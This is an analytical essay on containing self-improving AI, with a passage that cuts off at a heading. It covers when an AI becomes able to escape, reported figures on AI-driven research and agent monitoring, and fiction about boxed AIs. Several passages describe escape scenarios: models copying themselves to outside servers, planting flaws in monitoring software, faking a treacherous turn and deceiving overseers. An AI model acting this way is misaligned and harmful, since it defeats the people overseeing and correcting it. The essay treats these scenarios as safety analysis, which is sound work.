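# Containing a self-improving AI once it can escape: when to intervene, and what stories about AI boxes teach

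## What it means for an AI to be able to escape

An AI box is an arrangement that confines an AI to isolated computers and leaves it only narrow channels to the outside, such as a text window that one person reads. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such boxes for decades, and their worry has stayed much the same: an AI that keeps growing more capable may one day be able to leave. For most of that time no system came close. In 2026 the matter became practical. AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the research behind the next models, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) caused several hacking incidents, as The Indian Express recounted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

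Suppose an AI system has not tried to escape, but the company's engineers believe it would probably succeed if it did. They can shut it down, confine it more tightly, or let it run while they watch. If they shut it down, they lose the work it does, and perhaps their lead over a rival who carries on. Tighter confinement makes the system less useful, and nobody can be sure that it will hold. If they let the system run, they are relying on noticing trouble early enough to act. The choice would be hard even if they fully understood their situation, which they usually would not.

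### The terms

A self-improving AI makes itself or its successors more capable, so each gain can speed up the next. The complete version is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves that term for an AI capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that other companies use the term more loosely, and some count any AI feedback on improving a model. By the loose definition, self-improvement has gone on for years, since engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, but nobody has shown it by the strict definition. Much of the disagreement over whether self-improvement has "begun" comes from this difference in definitions.

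A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An AI could become able to escape a badly built box long before it reached that level.

Containment means keeping an AI's effects within limits its operators set, or forcing the AI back within them, and a box is one way to do this. An AI escapes when it acts or runs outside the systems its operators meant to confine it to. A copy running on a stranger's servers has escaped, and so has an agent that stays on its own machine but reaches into other people's. An AI can escape without wanting freedom or anything else. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, divides the problem of boxing into two questions: whether people can stop the AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can stop it from talking someone into letting it out. The person whose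 job is to refuse to let it out is called the gatekeeper.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. An AI can escape without this happening. If an agent gets out of a test environment but halts as soon as its operators revoke its passwords, they have not lost control of it. Operators could also lose control of an AI that never escapes, if too much depended on it for anyone to dare switch it off.

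Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown even when the AI could resist. A corrigible AI's ability to escape would matter much less, because it would return when its operators told it to. In a treacherous turn, by contrast, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its operators once it expects to win. While they are weak, a corrigible AI and one that will later turn look the same from outside. This has led to a long argument about timing, which a later section covers.

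### Four moments

An AI is able to escape if an attempt would probably succeed, whether or not it has ever made one. This depends on both the AI and its box. The same model may be able to escape from one laboratory but not another, and it may become able to escape overnight, without changing, because somebody opened a network connection.

Four moments matter for deciding when to act:

- ability, when the AI becomes able to escape;
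- the sign, when someone notices evidence of danger;
- the escape itself;
- the point of no return, after which no available human action would restore control.

An AI can become able to escape weeks before anyone sees a sign of it, so that list is not a timetable. In an invented example, a company uses a model called Heron to speed up its own research on computers with no open connection to the internet. On 3 March a routine update makes Heron much better at finding flaws in software, and from that day it would get out four times in five if it tried. Nobody tests for this. Heron does not try, and nothing in the logs changes. On 20 April an engineer sees Heron examining a server unrelated to its task. On 2 May Heron copies itself to rented machines elsewhere, and by June there are more copies than anyone could find. The moments follow the order of the list in this case. The company had twelve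 days between the sign and the escape, but it never knew that for the seven weeks before the sign, Heron had stayed inside only because it did not try to leave.

These events could have happened in a different order. If Heron had made a clumsy attempt in January, when it was still too weak to succeed, the company would have seen a sign before Heron was able to escape. That would have been a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger while there is still time to act. If no engineer had read the logs in April, the first sign might have been a complaint from a hosting company in July, after both the escape and the point of no return. A model can even escape before it counts as able to, since one with a one-in-ten chance of success may try and get lucky.

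In a harder variant, Heron stays where it is and writes hidden flaws into the company's monitoring software and into the model that will replace it. Somebody could still cut the power in May, but nobody has a reason to, and by the time anyone does, cutting the power to one model will no longer help. Whether the point of no return has passed in May depends on whether an action is "available" when no one knows it is needed. It seems better to count it as available. Otherwise the point of no return would shift with what people happened to notice, and we couldn't ask how much a better alarm would have helped.

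In every version, nothing visible marks the moment when the AI becomes able to escape. People can find out only by testing whether it can break out of a copy of its box. Success proves that the AI can already escape, but failure doesn't fully prove that it can't, because the testers may have set the task up badly or the AI may have held back.

### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would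 be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later literature on control is about this condition.

Whether an explosion follows from Good's premises depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose the first new generation takes a year to build and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of its predecessor. The total time is then 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which for *q* below 1 never exceeds 1/(1 − *q*) years. If *q* is one half, an unlimited number of generations would fit within two years if there were no physical limits. If *q* is 1 or more, because the improvements get harder at least as fast as the designers get better, progress continues without an explosion. Good's argument does not establish the value of *q*, and nobody can derive it from first principles.

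Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. The argument depends on a very large speed advantage, which an AI might not have. It also assumes that the masters act on the advice, which would be hard for them to avoid because they built the machine to get advice.

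The philosopher David Chalmers raised a similar difficulty in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He considered a "leakproof" singularity, in which people create the AI inside a simulated world and let no information pass in either direction, so that it can neither learn about them nor influence them. He observed that a perfectly leakproof version would be pointless, since merely looking at the AI lets information out. Because any useful box leaks some information, it makes more sense to ask how much it leaks, and to whom, than whether it leaks. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds as a precaution, because people could watch how an AI behaves there before giving it any access to the real world.

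In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classed boxing as one form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as distinct from methods that shape what the AI wants. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) used the same division, listing shut-off mechanisms and tripwires alongside restricted environments, and reported general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against superintelligence. LessWrong's wiki is about as pessimistic about the long run, but says a box may add some safety during development.

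A box that holds for only six more months could still be very valuable to engineers whose system can probably get out. But they would have to know when the box will stop holding, and that date is hard to guess when the system is improving itself.

### AI doing AI research in late 2026

One measure of how fast AI systems are improving themselves is the share of AI research they perform. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It measured the share on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.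 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, at which AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. None had reached AL5, at which an AI would find a problem, devise and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved.

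Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from its own Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot check it. It also measures a share of work rather than speed, and a company could hand over the easiest quarter of its tasks without getting any faster.

Anthropic's own safety threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold because it found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

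METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since studied the same question and reached a higher estimate. It spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. It also found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, as KSL reported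 in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its line, according to a comment that the blogger thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The central numbers fall slightly short of that line. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made the company roughly 1.7 times as fast. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true value could be on either side of the line.

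*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports several reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, and the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding.

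Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

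No known system is a runaway self-improver. Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, and METR concluded, in McCandlish's summary, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. One doubling of pace over a year also falls far short of Good's series, in which each generation must arrive sooner than the last. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and it is indeed naive, since the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. Still, what outsiders know lags behind what exists. METR's evidence included three models, trained between July and October, that Anthropic had not released.

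An AI that does a company's research needs code, computing power and access to internal systems, all of which a strict box would withhold. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and over the month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and passes about 50 of those to people. A person would therefore see a faint first sign of danger by this route only if software had ranked its transcript in the top one in 2,000 of those flagged.

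## Stories about boxed and escaped AIs, and what can be learned from them

Until a few years ago, nobody had logs of a real escape, so anyone who wanted to think through how an AI might leave its box, and how its keepers would respond, had to invent a case. Novelists did this first, and people who study AI risk later used stories to make arguments. Seven of these stories, from 1966 to 2025, cover most of the situations in the theory, from a test on an isolated space station to a program that nobody knew was loose.

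### Three works of fiction before the web, and a film

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), set in the 1990s, the United States of North America hands its nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the president's announcement to the world that a machine has been responsible for the nation's defence since eight o'clock that morning, and the assurance that "no human being can touch Colossus". The mountain protects the machine from people but does not contain it. Charles Forbin, its designer, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but he has left out the safeguards because, as SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015) explains, they would have made it vulnerable. His reasoning has some merit, because if the president can disable the deterrent, so can an enemy who reaches the switch or threatens the president.

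Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. The two computers start with mathematics and move on to scientific theories beyond anything people know, too fast for either side to monitor, and the frightened leaders cut the connection. They have acted on the first clear sign of danger, about as early as could be expected, but they are already too late. Each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people still die. Forbin and Guardian's creator then try a slower approach, having technicians disable the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices the sabotage, sets off the warhead in its silo and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles. It also orders Forbin to build its successor, a still more advanced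 computer, on the Isle of Wight.

Colossus never leaves its mountain and doesn't need to, because its operators gave it control of the missiles. The point of no return therefore comes at eight o'clock on the first morning, before anyone has seen a warning sign. Colossus is stopped in Jones's two sequels, but he had to introduce Martians to do it, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* remarks that the later books dilute the warning of the first. The 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps the structure of the first book. Strange Horizons describes the film's computer as developing at an exponential rate until it eclipses all human knowledge. The screenwriter added another attempt at control, in which programmers try to overload the machine with a doctored test program and Colossus has them shot.

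The plot depends on a government permanently giving up control before it has found out how the machine behaves. The reviewer at SFFWorld thought the characters were too trusting and expected that people today would insist on years of testing and many safeguards.

In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer network called TITAN runs much of civilisation in the mid-21st century. It carries out a demolition job in a way that is perfectly logical but nearly kills people. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, wants to give the network common sense, which would amount to making it a true AI. Before anyone installs the upgrade, he and the government want to test whether they could still shut such a system down if it turned on them. They put a version named Spartacus in charge of a space station, give it a strong survival instinct and a fleet of repair drones, and provoke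 it. If the test goes wrong, they can shut the system down and destroy the station, according to the synopsis of *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan, 2015), which reprints the novel.

Dyer provokes Spartacus in steps, according to the hobbyDB blurb for *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow 04*. When he switches off one of the main power supplies, Spartacus finds other paths to the power. When he closes those paths, it builds more. When he physically disconnects the hardware, it sends drones to repair the connections. It is then close to learning that it can prevent problems by stopping whatever causes them, which in this case is people. A LibraryThing review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* highlights Hogan's point that a computer can threaten humans without knowing they exist. It only has to discover by trial and error that some action serves its goal.

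The humans lose the contest they set up. A final military assault saves lives but doesn't shut Spartacus down. The fighting ends when Spartacus comes to see people as fellow intelligences, in time to put off a nuclear explosion aboard the station. TC (1999), in a review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, complained that the fight crowds out the question Hogan began with, whether an AI would threaten people at all. The complaint is fair. Dyer asked whether people could switch the machine off and found that they could not. The machine then turned out to be friendly for reasons no one had planned.

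Another reviewer on LibraryThing says the experiment's fatal flaw is that nobody told Spartacus it was an experiment. But if Spartacus had known, its behaviour would have meant less, since it could have played along. A worse problem is that Dyer tested a machine with an implanted survival instinct, under attack, while the upgrade meant for Earth would have had no such instinct and faced no attack. One station is also not much like a network that spans a planet. If the team had managed to shut Spartacus down, they would have learned little about TITAN. They learned more from failing, because if people can't switch off a system on a station they built for the purpose, they would probably find it even harder on Earth.

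In both novels people know where the machine is, but in Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) a program operates on the network without anyone knowing it is a program. Hackers who meet in a shared virtual world fall under the influence of a newcomer, the Mailman, who never joins them there and answers messages only after long delays. Two of the hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, realise that he is taking over the world's computer systems. They seize as much computing power as they can and defeat him, but the fight badly damages systems that the whole economy relies on.

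The Mailman is a security program from an abandoned government research project, designed to run inside a larger system and slowly grow. The managers had cancelled the project years before, but somebody seems to have left a copy running. The long delays occurred because the program was slow and needed hours to produce a passable imitation of a person. So the managers did intervene early, but they didn't make sure that cancelling the project also shut down the program. Vinge's happy outcome also depends on that slowness, and on the convenient fact that two talented people could gather enough computing power to fight on even terms. Even then, part of the program survives, because Erythrina keeps its core and gradually builds a copy of herself on top of it.

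In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, has built a humanlike robot called Ava and keeps her behind glass and electronic locks in a remote house. He invites Caleb, a young programmer, to spend a week interviewing her and judge whether she has a mind. During power cuts, when the cameras are off, Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan, and Caleb decides to help her escape. Nathan finds out and tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape, and that she has passed. Nathan thinks he has caught the plot in time, but Caleb has already altered the locks. Nathan tries to force Ava back into her room and is killed. Ava leaves Caleb locked in the house and flies away in the helicopter that came to collect him.

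Nathan had chosen a sign to watch for, and he saw it through a hidden camera and understood it. He failed because he treated the sign as the end of the test and had no plan in case it came after the escape had begun. He also had no colleagues. The film could not have ended as it does if changing the locks had required approval from someone outside the house, or if Caleb, the gatekeeper, had been unable to change them himself. Yudkowsky had made a role-playing game out of a similar situation more than a decade before, and a later section covers what people have learned from it.

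### Stories that researchers wrote as arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and one of the first people to work full time on AI risk, tells a story from the point of view of those inside the box in *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The people of a world where the average IQ is 140 notice stars changing in brightness, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about a month and a half they have received 4,194,304 bits, which form something like a picture. The changes then stop, and the next picture arrives ten years later. Physicists and cryptographers spend those ten years studying every regularity in the data, and by the third picture they have a fair theory of the physics of another universe, one with more dimensions than theirs. Much later they realise that they live in a simulation and that the senders, who are not very intelligent, are trying to teach them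 the word for "rock".

Humanity decides to get out. It pretends to be stupid, works out the senders' psychology, persuades them to grant access to their internet, and finds a stranger there who will mix some vials that arrive by mail. Between the first conversation and the end, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The senders never try to stop the escape because they never suspect anything. The story tells a treacherous turn from the point of view of the side that carries it out, and it works on readers because they have been rooting for the humans.

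Half a billion years in three days is a ratio of about 60 billion to one. The ten years between pictures would last about five thousandths of a second for the senders. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, which already seemed a lot to assume, and Yudkowsky's humans are some 60,000 times faster than that. If the prisoners thought only fifty times faster than their captors, three days would give them five months of thought, which might be enough for a clever plan but not for a civilisation to study every frame for a decade. Fast thinkers would also gain little without data to think about, so Yudkowsky makes a claim about data too. He accepts that each new bit can on average rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he points out that this limit is extremely generous, and that people who say information is limited tend to assume the limit lies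 near what humans manage. He even claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

The general point about limits is sound. The apple example is less convincing, because Newton's much simpler theory fits three frames of an apple equally well, and Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be among the hypotheses. Guessing how to manipulate someone from scraps of data is harder in one respect, since many different psychologies could produce the same scraps. Yudkowsky's prisoners learn most of what they need by eventually getting the senders to talk to them, so the channel matters as much as their speed. In 2024 Rational Animations released a film of the story, adapted by Arthur Frost and, according to Frost's text, reviewed by Yudkowsky.

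*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is closer to a forecast. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over its research. By September 2027, some 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are working there at about fifty times human thinking speed. Staff then find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about its work on making its successor safe. With a Chinese company only about two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has an ending for each choice.

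If the committee races ahead, the company patches the problems it can see. Agent-4 keeps working and designs a successor loyal to itself. People hand over more and more to the AIs, which by 2030 no longer need them and kill them. If the committee slows down, it cuts the shared memory through which the copies coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a very small group ends up with enormous power. AI 2027 does not recommend the slower path as written.

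This is the only one of the seven in which people have a warning sign, still have control and know that they are making a choice. The good ending assumes that the evidence turns up before Agent-4 finishes its successor, and that the researchers solve within months a problem they had failed to solve for years. If either assumption is wrong, the committee could vote to slow down and still lose.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is mostly argument, but in the middle Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about a model called Sable. Its developer runs it on a huge number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. During that work, Sable does much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and it develops its own aims. Later it copies itself onto computers that the developer doesn't control, and the developer doesn't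 notice. Sable hides, earns money, recruits help and eventually causes a plague, after which people depend on AI for treatment and give it still more resources. Everyone eventually dies, because people fight the plague without knowing that an AI is behind it and act against Sable too late or never.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would differ from the ones they describe. They claim more confidence about the ending than about the route, much as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Finding a weak step in the plot therefore doesn't refute their argument, but the plot doesn't support it either. Any support has to come from the case they make elsewhere that Sable has aims its makers did not choose and can pursue them unseen.

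| Story | What confines the AI | When people first act against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Nothing; its fortress keeps people out | At the first sign, after it controls the missiles | Colossus rules the world |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | An isolated space station | Before deployment, as a test | Shutdown fails, then Spartacus makes peace |
| *True Names* | Only its own slowness | Long after the escape | Two hackers defeat it at great cost |
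| *Ex Machina* | Locked rooms and one overseer | During the escape | Ava leaves and the overseer dies |
| *That Alien Message* | A slow data link | Never | The keepers lose without noticing |
| *AI 2027* | Company security and monitoring | At the first sign, while they still have control | Control if they slow down, extinction if they race |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Company computers and monitors | After the escape, without knowing what they face | Extinction |

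### Why a plot is not evidence

In this table, the people who act before they have lost control mostly live, and the others mostly don't. Acting early may be good advice, but these seven stories are no evidence for it, because the people who wrote them also decided how they would end.

Yudkowsky had made this argument himself in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), seven months before he published the alien story. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for fiction. Yudkowsky was tired of bringing up advanced AI and hearing about *The Terminator*. People protested that they did not believe the film, but he thought they still treated it as a historical case from another planet when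 they asked whether history would repeat itself.

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Even if superintelligent machines were easy to contain, Jones would almost certainly not have written a novel in which Colossus works well, and Putnam would not have published it. Writers would produce stories about machines that break loose whether or not real machines are likely to, so these stories, however many there are, provide almost no evidence about what real machines would do.

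Yudkowsky adds that a storyteller has to be specific. Characters may be ignorant, but the author can't write that the hero's weapon was a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole plot has about an 11% chance, although a reader who finds every step plausible will come away thinking it likely. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. A risk can still be high when every particular story about it is improbable, if many different routes lead to the same outcome. The risk then depends on how many routes there are and how likely they are, and a story about one route is little evidence of either.

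He makes a similar point about where ideas come from. A scenario may be so specific that its odds at the outset are one in 2 to the power of 100. It then takes 98 bits of evidence, each doubling the odds, to bring it to about one in four, where it is worth considering. Five more bits raise the odds to eight to one in its favour. Almost all the evidence is needed to pick the scenario out from the others, and a person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Starting from the film also leads people to discuss robot armies and who will win, and makes it hard for them to consider an AI against which there would be no long struggle.

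Yudkowsky admits that he has also treated fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in one of Vinge's novels to argue that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing about a fictional person.

### What a story can do all the same

Yudkowsky kept writing stories, which seems to conflict with all of this. The usual reply is that stories don't have to supply data to be useful. A writer can use one to show that something is possible, expose a hidden assumption, or let people rehearse a decision.

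A story shows that something is possible only if every step in it is possible. Feeling plausible is not enough, since readers easily accept time travel. The claim that a prisoner on a narrow channel can't learn enough to be dangerous is universal, so a single coherent counterexample would refute it. The alien story offers one, but only for prisoners who are 60 billion times faster than their keepers, which leaves open what happens when they are fifty times faster.

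A story needs less support to expose an assumption, because the reader can check the assumption without the story. The government in Jones's *Colossus* believed that a weapon no enemy could disable would make it safer. It overlooked that such a weapon might be one nobody could disable, including the government itself. That point holds whether or not such a computer will ever exist. Some of Yudkowsky's readers have accused him of slipping evidence in through fictional dialogues by giving better examples to the character who agrees with him. The reply was that the examples were real facts, and only the speaker was invented. Readers can check real facts without relying on the speaker, but the complaint stands where the examples are also invented.

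Rehearsal seems to me the most practical of the three uses for a company or a government, and *AI 2027* was clearly written for that purpose.

A committee member who has read both endings has already imagined facing weak evidence of deception with a rival two months behind, and can work out in advance what evidence would be enough to act on. The story is useful for raising that question, but its plot is not evidence that slowing down leads to one ending and racing to the other. Rehearsing with a single story may also leave people prepared for that story but slow to recognise a different one.

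### What fiction gets wrong in a predictable way

Writers distort the subject in known directions, so readers can partly correct for it. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's 2002 remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Bostrom adds that this outcome may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots.

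Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for very long lives but fear losing their humanity along the way; they hope for ease but fear becoming obsolete; they hope that machines will gratify their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another; and they hope for dominance over others but fear an uprising by the machines that provide it. Cave and Dihal argue that whether a story fulfills the hope or the fear depends on control. *Colossus* is an example of the last pair, since the president wants an unbeatable weapon and ends up ruled by it.

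In *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors* (2023), Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction tells dramas for a human audience, so it makes AI humanlike or autonomous whatever the technology can do, and works better as a metaphor for human affairs than as a forecast. On this reading, *Ex Machina* is largely about men who build and judge women. Hermann also holds that the real risks lie in surveillance, discrimination and exploitation by governments and companies, and that the idea of conscious machines distracts from them. Her argument about fiction has held up better than her argument about risk, because the AI agents behind the hacking incidents of 2026 acted with a good deal of autonomy, and nobody had to settle whether they were conscious.

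Three distortions bear directly on when to intervene. One is the idea that an AI can be stopped by pulling a single plug, which many films use because audiences like a switch that somebody can reach. Hogan rightly rejects this idea by having Spartacus find new power faster than Dyer can cut it off. A company today would also have to find every copy of the AI. Anthropic alone runs tens of thousands of agents at a time, and cutting the power to one machine would do little to stop the rest.

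Another is the lone genius or lone villain. *Who makes AI?* (2023), a study of a century of influential films by Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, found that film-makers often present AI scientists as geniuses. Nathan, alone in his locked house, is a clear example. One person makes a better character than a security department, but a story's failures then tend to come from that person's personality. In a real company, several teams might each see part of a sign and assume that another team was dealing with it. Among the seven, only *AI 2027* gives much attention to a decision made by a committee.

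The last-minute rescue does the most harm to thinking about timing. A story needs to sustain tension, so the decisive action comes near the end, and in the cheerful versions it comes just in time. In Hogan's story, the nuclear explosion comes only after Spartacus has had its change of heart. Writers who want to warn people make the ending a bad one but keep the late climax. Stories almost never show an engineer noticing something odd in the second week, her manager pausing the system, and nothing else happening. Even if such early stops were common, readers couldn't learn from fiction whether they worked well or were wasteful.

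Distorted stories may also affect AI systems themselves, since language models learn from text that includes many stories about rebellious AIs. A later section discusses experiments on whether this changes the models' behavior.

### Which lessons survive

A fair test of a lesson from fiction is whether its reasoning still holds without the characters. The lesson of *Colossus* about off switches passes, because operators who remove every means of stopping a system to keep an enemy from stopping it can't stop it either. The point that an AI can be beyond control without leaving its box also passes. People who watch only for an escape will miss an AI that already has authority over something vital outside the box.

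*True Names* teaches that cancelling a project does not delete the copies, a lesson that applies even without an AI like the Mailman. A company that wants to be able to stop a model has to know where every copy is running. Hogan's story suggests testing a shutdown before deployment, in a place where failure is survivable, though a successful shutdown there proves less than a failed one.

The lesson of the alien story and the story of Sable is that a lack of warning signs is reassuring only to the extent that a hidden plan would have produced some. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is hiding a plan, that a harmless AI always produces clean logs, and that a scheming one produces them 95% of the time. After reading clean logs, an engineer should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%. *Ex Machina* suggests the rule that a gatekeeper should not be able to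 open the door alone, but the film is not evidence of how easily a real gatekeeper would give way.

The stories give no idea how often AIs would try to escape, or how often they would succeed. They are also no guide to an AI's motives. Spartacus has a survival instinct because Dyer's team put one in, and Colossus wants to rule because Jones wrote it that way. Nor do the stories give any reason to expect that a hostile AI will come to like people, or that it will reveal itself while people can still fight it. They don't even support the attractive idea that people do well when they act early, since *AI 2027* had to grant the slower committee a quick solution to a very hard research problem.

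The number an engineer most needs in deciding when to act is the time between the first sign and the point of no return. The stories don't help with this either, because in all seven the author made it up. In *Colossus* the sign comes when it is already too late, the committee in *AI 2027* has a matter of weeks, and the keepers in the alien story get no sign at all.

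## Formal arguments: can a superintelligence be contained or switched off?

The seven stories could not settle whether people can keep a superintelligence in a box, or switch it off if the box fails, because a writer can choose how a story ends. A formal argument might settle it, since its conclusion has to follow from its premises. But the premises also have to describe real machines and operators, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

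### A proof that no perfect test for harm exists

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible because of limits inherent in computing. They treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They define it as containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise.

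Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and gives the right answer. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has defined harm exactly, which would itself be very hard. They show that the procedure still cannot exist, because anyone who had it could solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in finite time, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that there is no such procedure. If one existed, a programmer could use it to build a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. The second program loops forever if the procedure reports "halts" and stops if it reports "runs forever". When the second program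 is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure reports about it, so the procedure is not correct for every program.

The proof about harm takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once that has finished, runs a routine that harms people.
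3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, this solves the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A perfect test for harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether this HaltHarm is dangerous.

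Alfonseca and colleagues apply Turing's result to containment by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a universal computer can run and could take at least one harmful action. They also draw on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Being superintelligent is such a property, so no general test could show that a superintelligence had arrived.

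### What is left of the title

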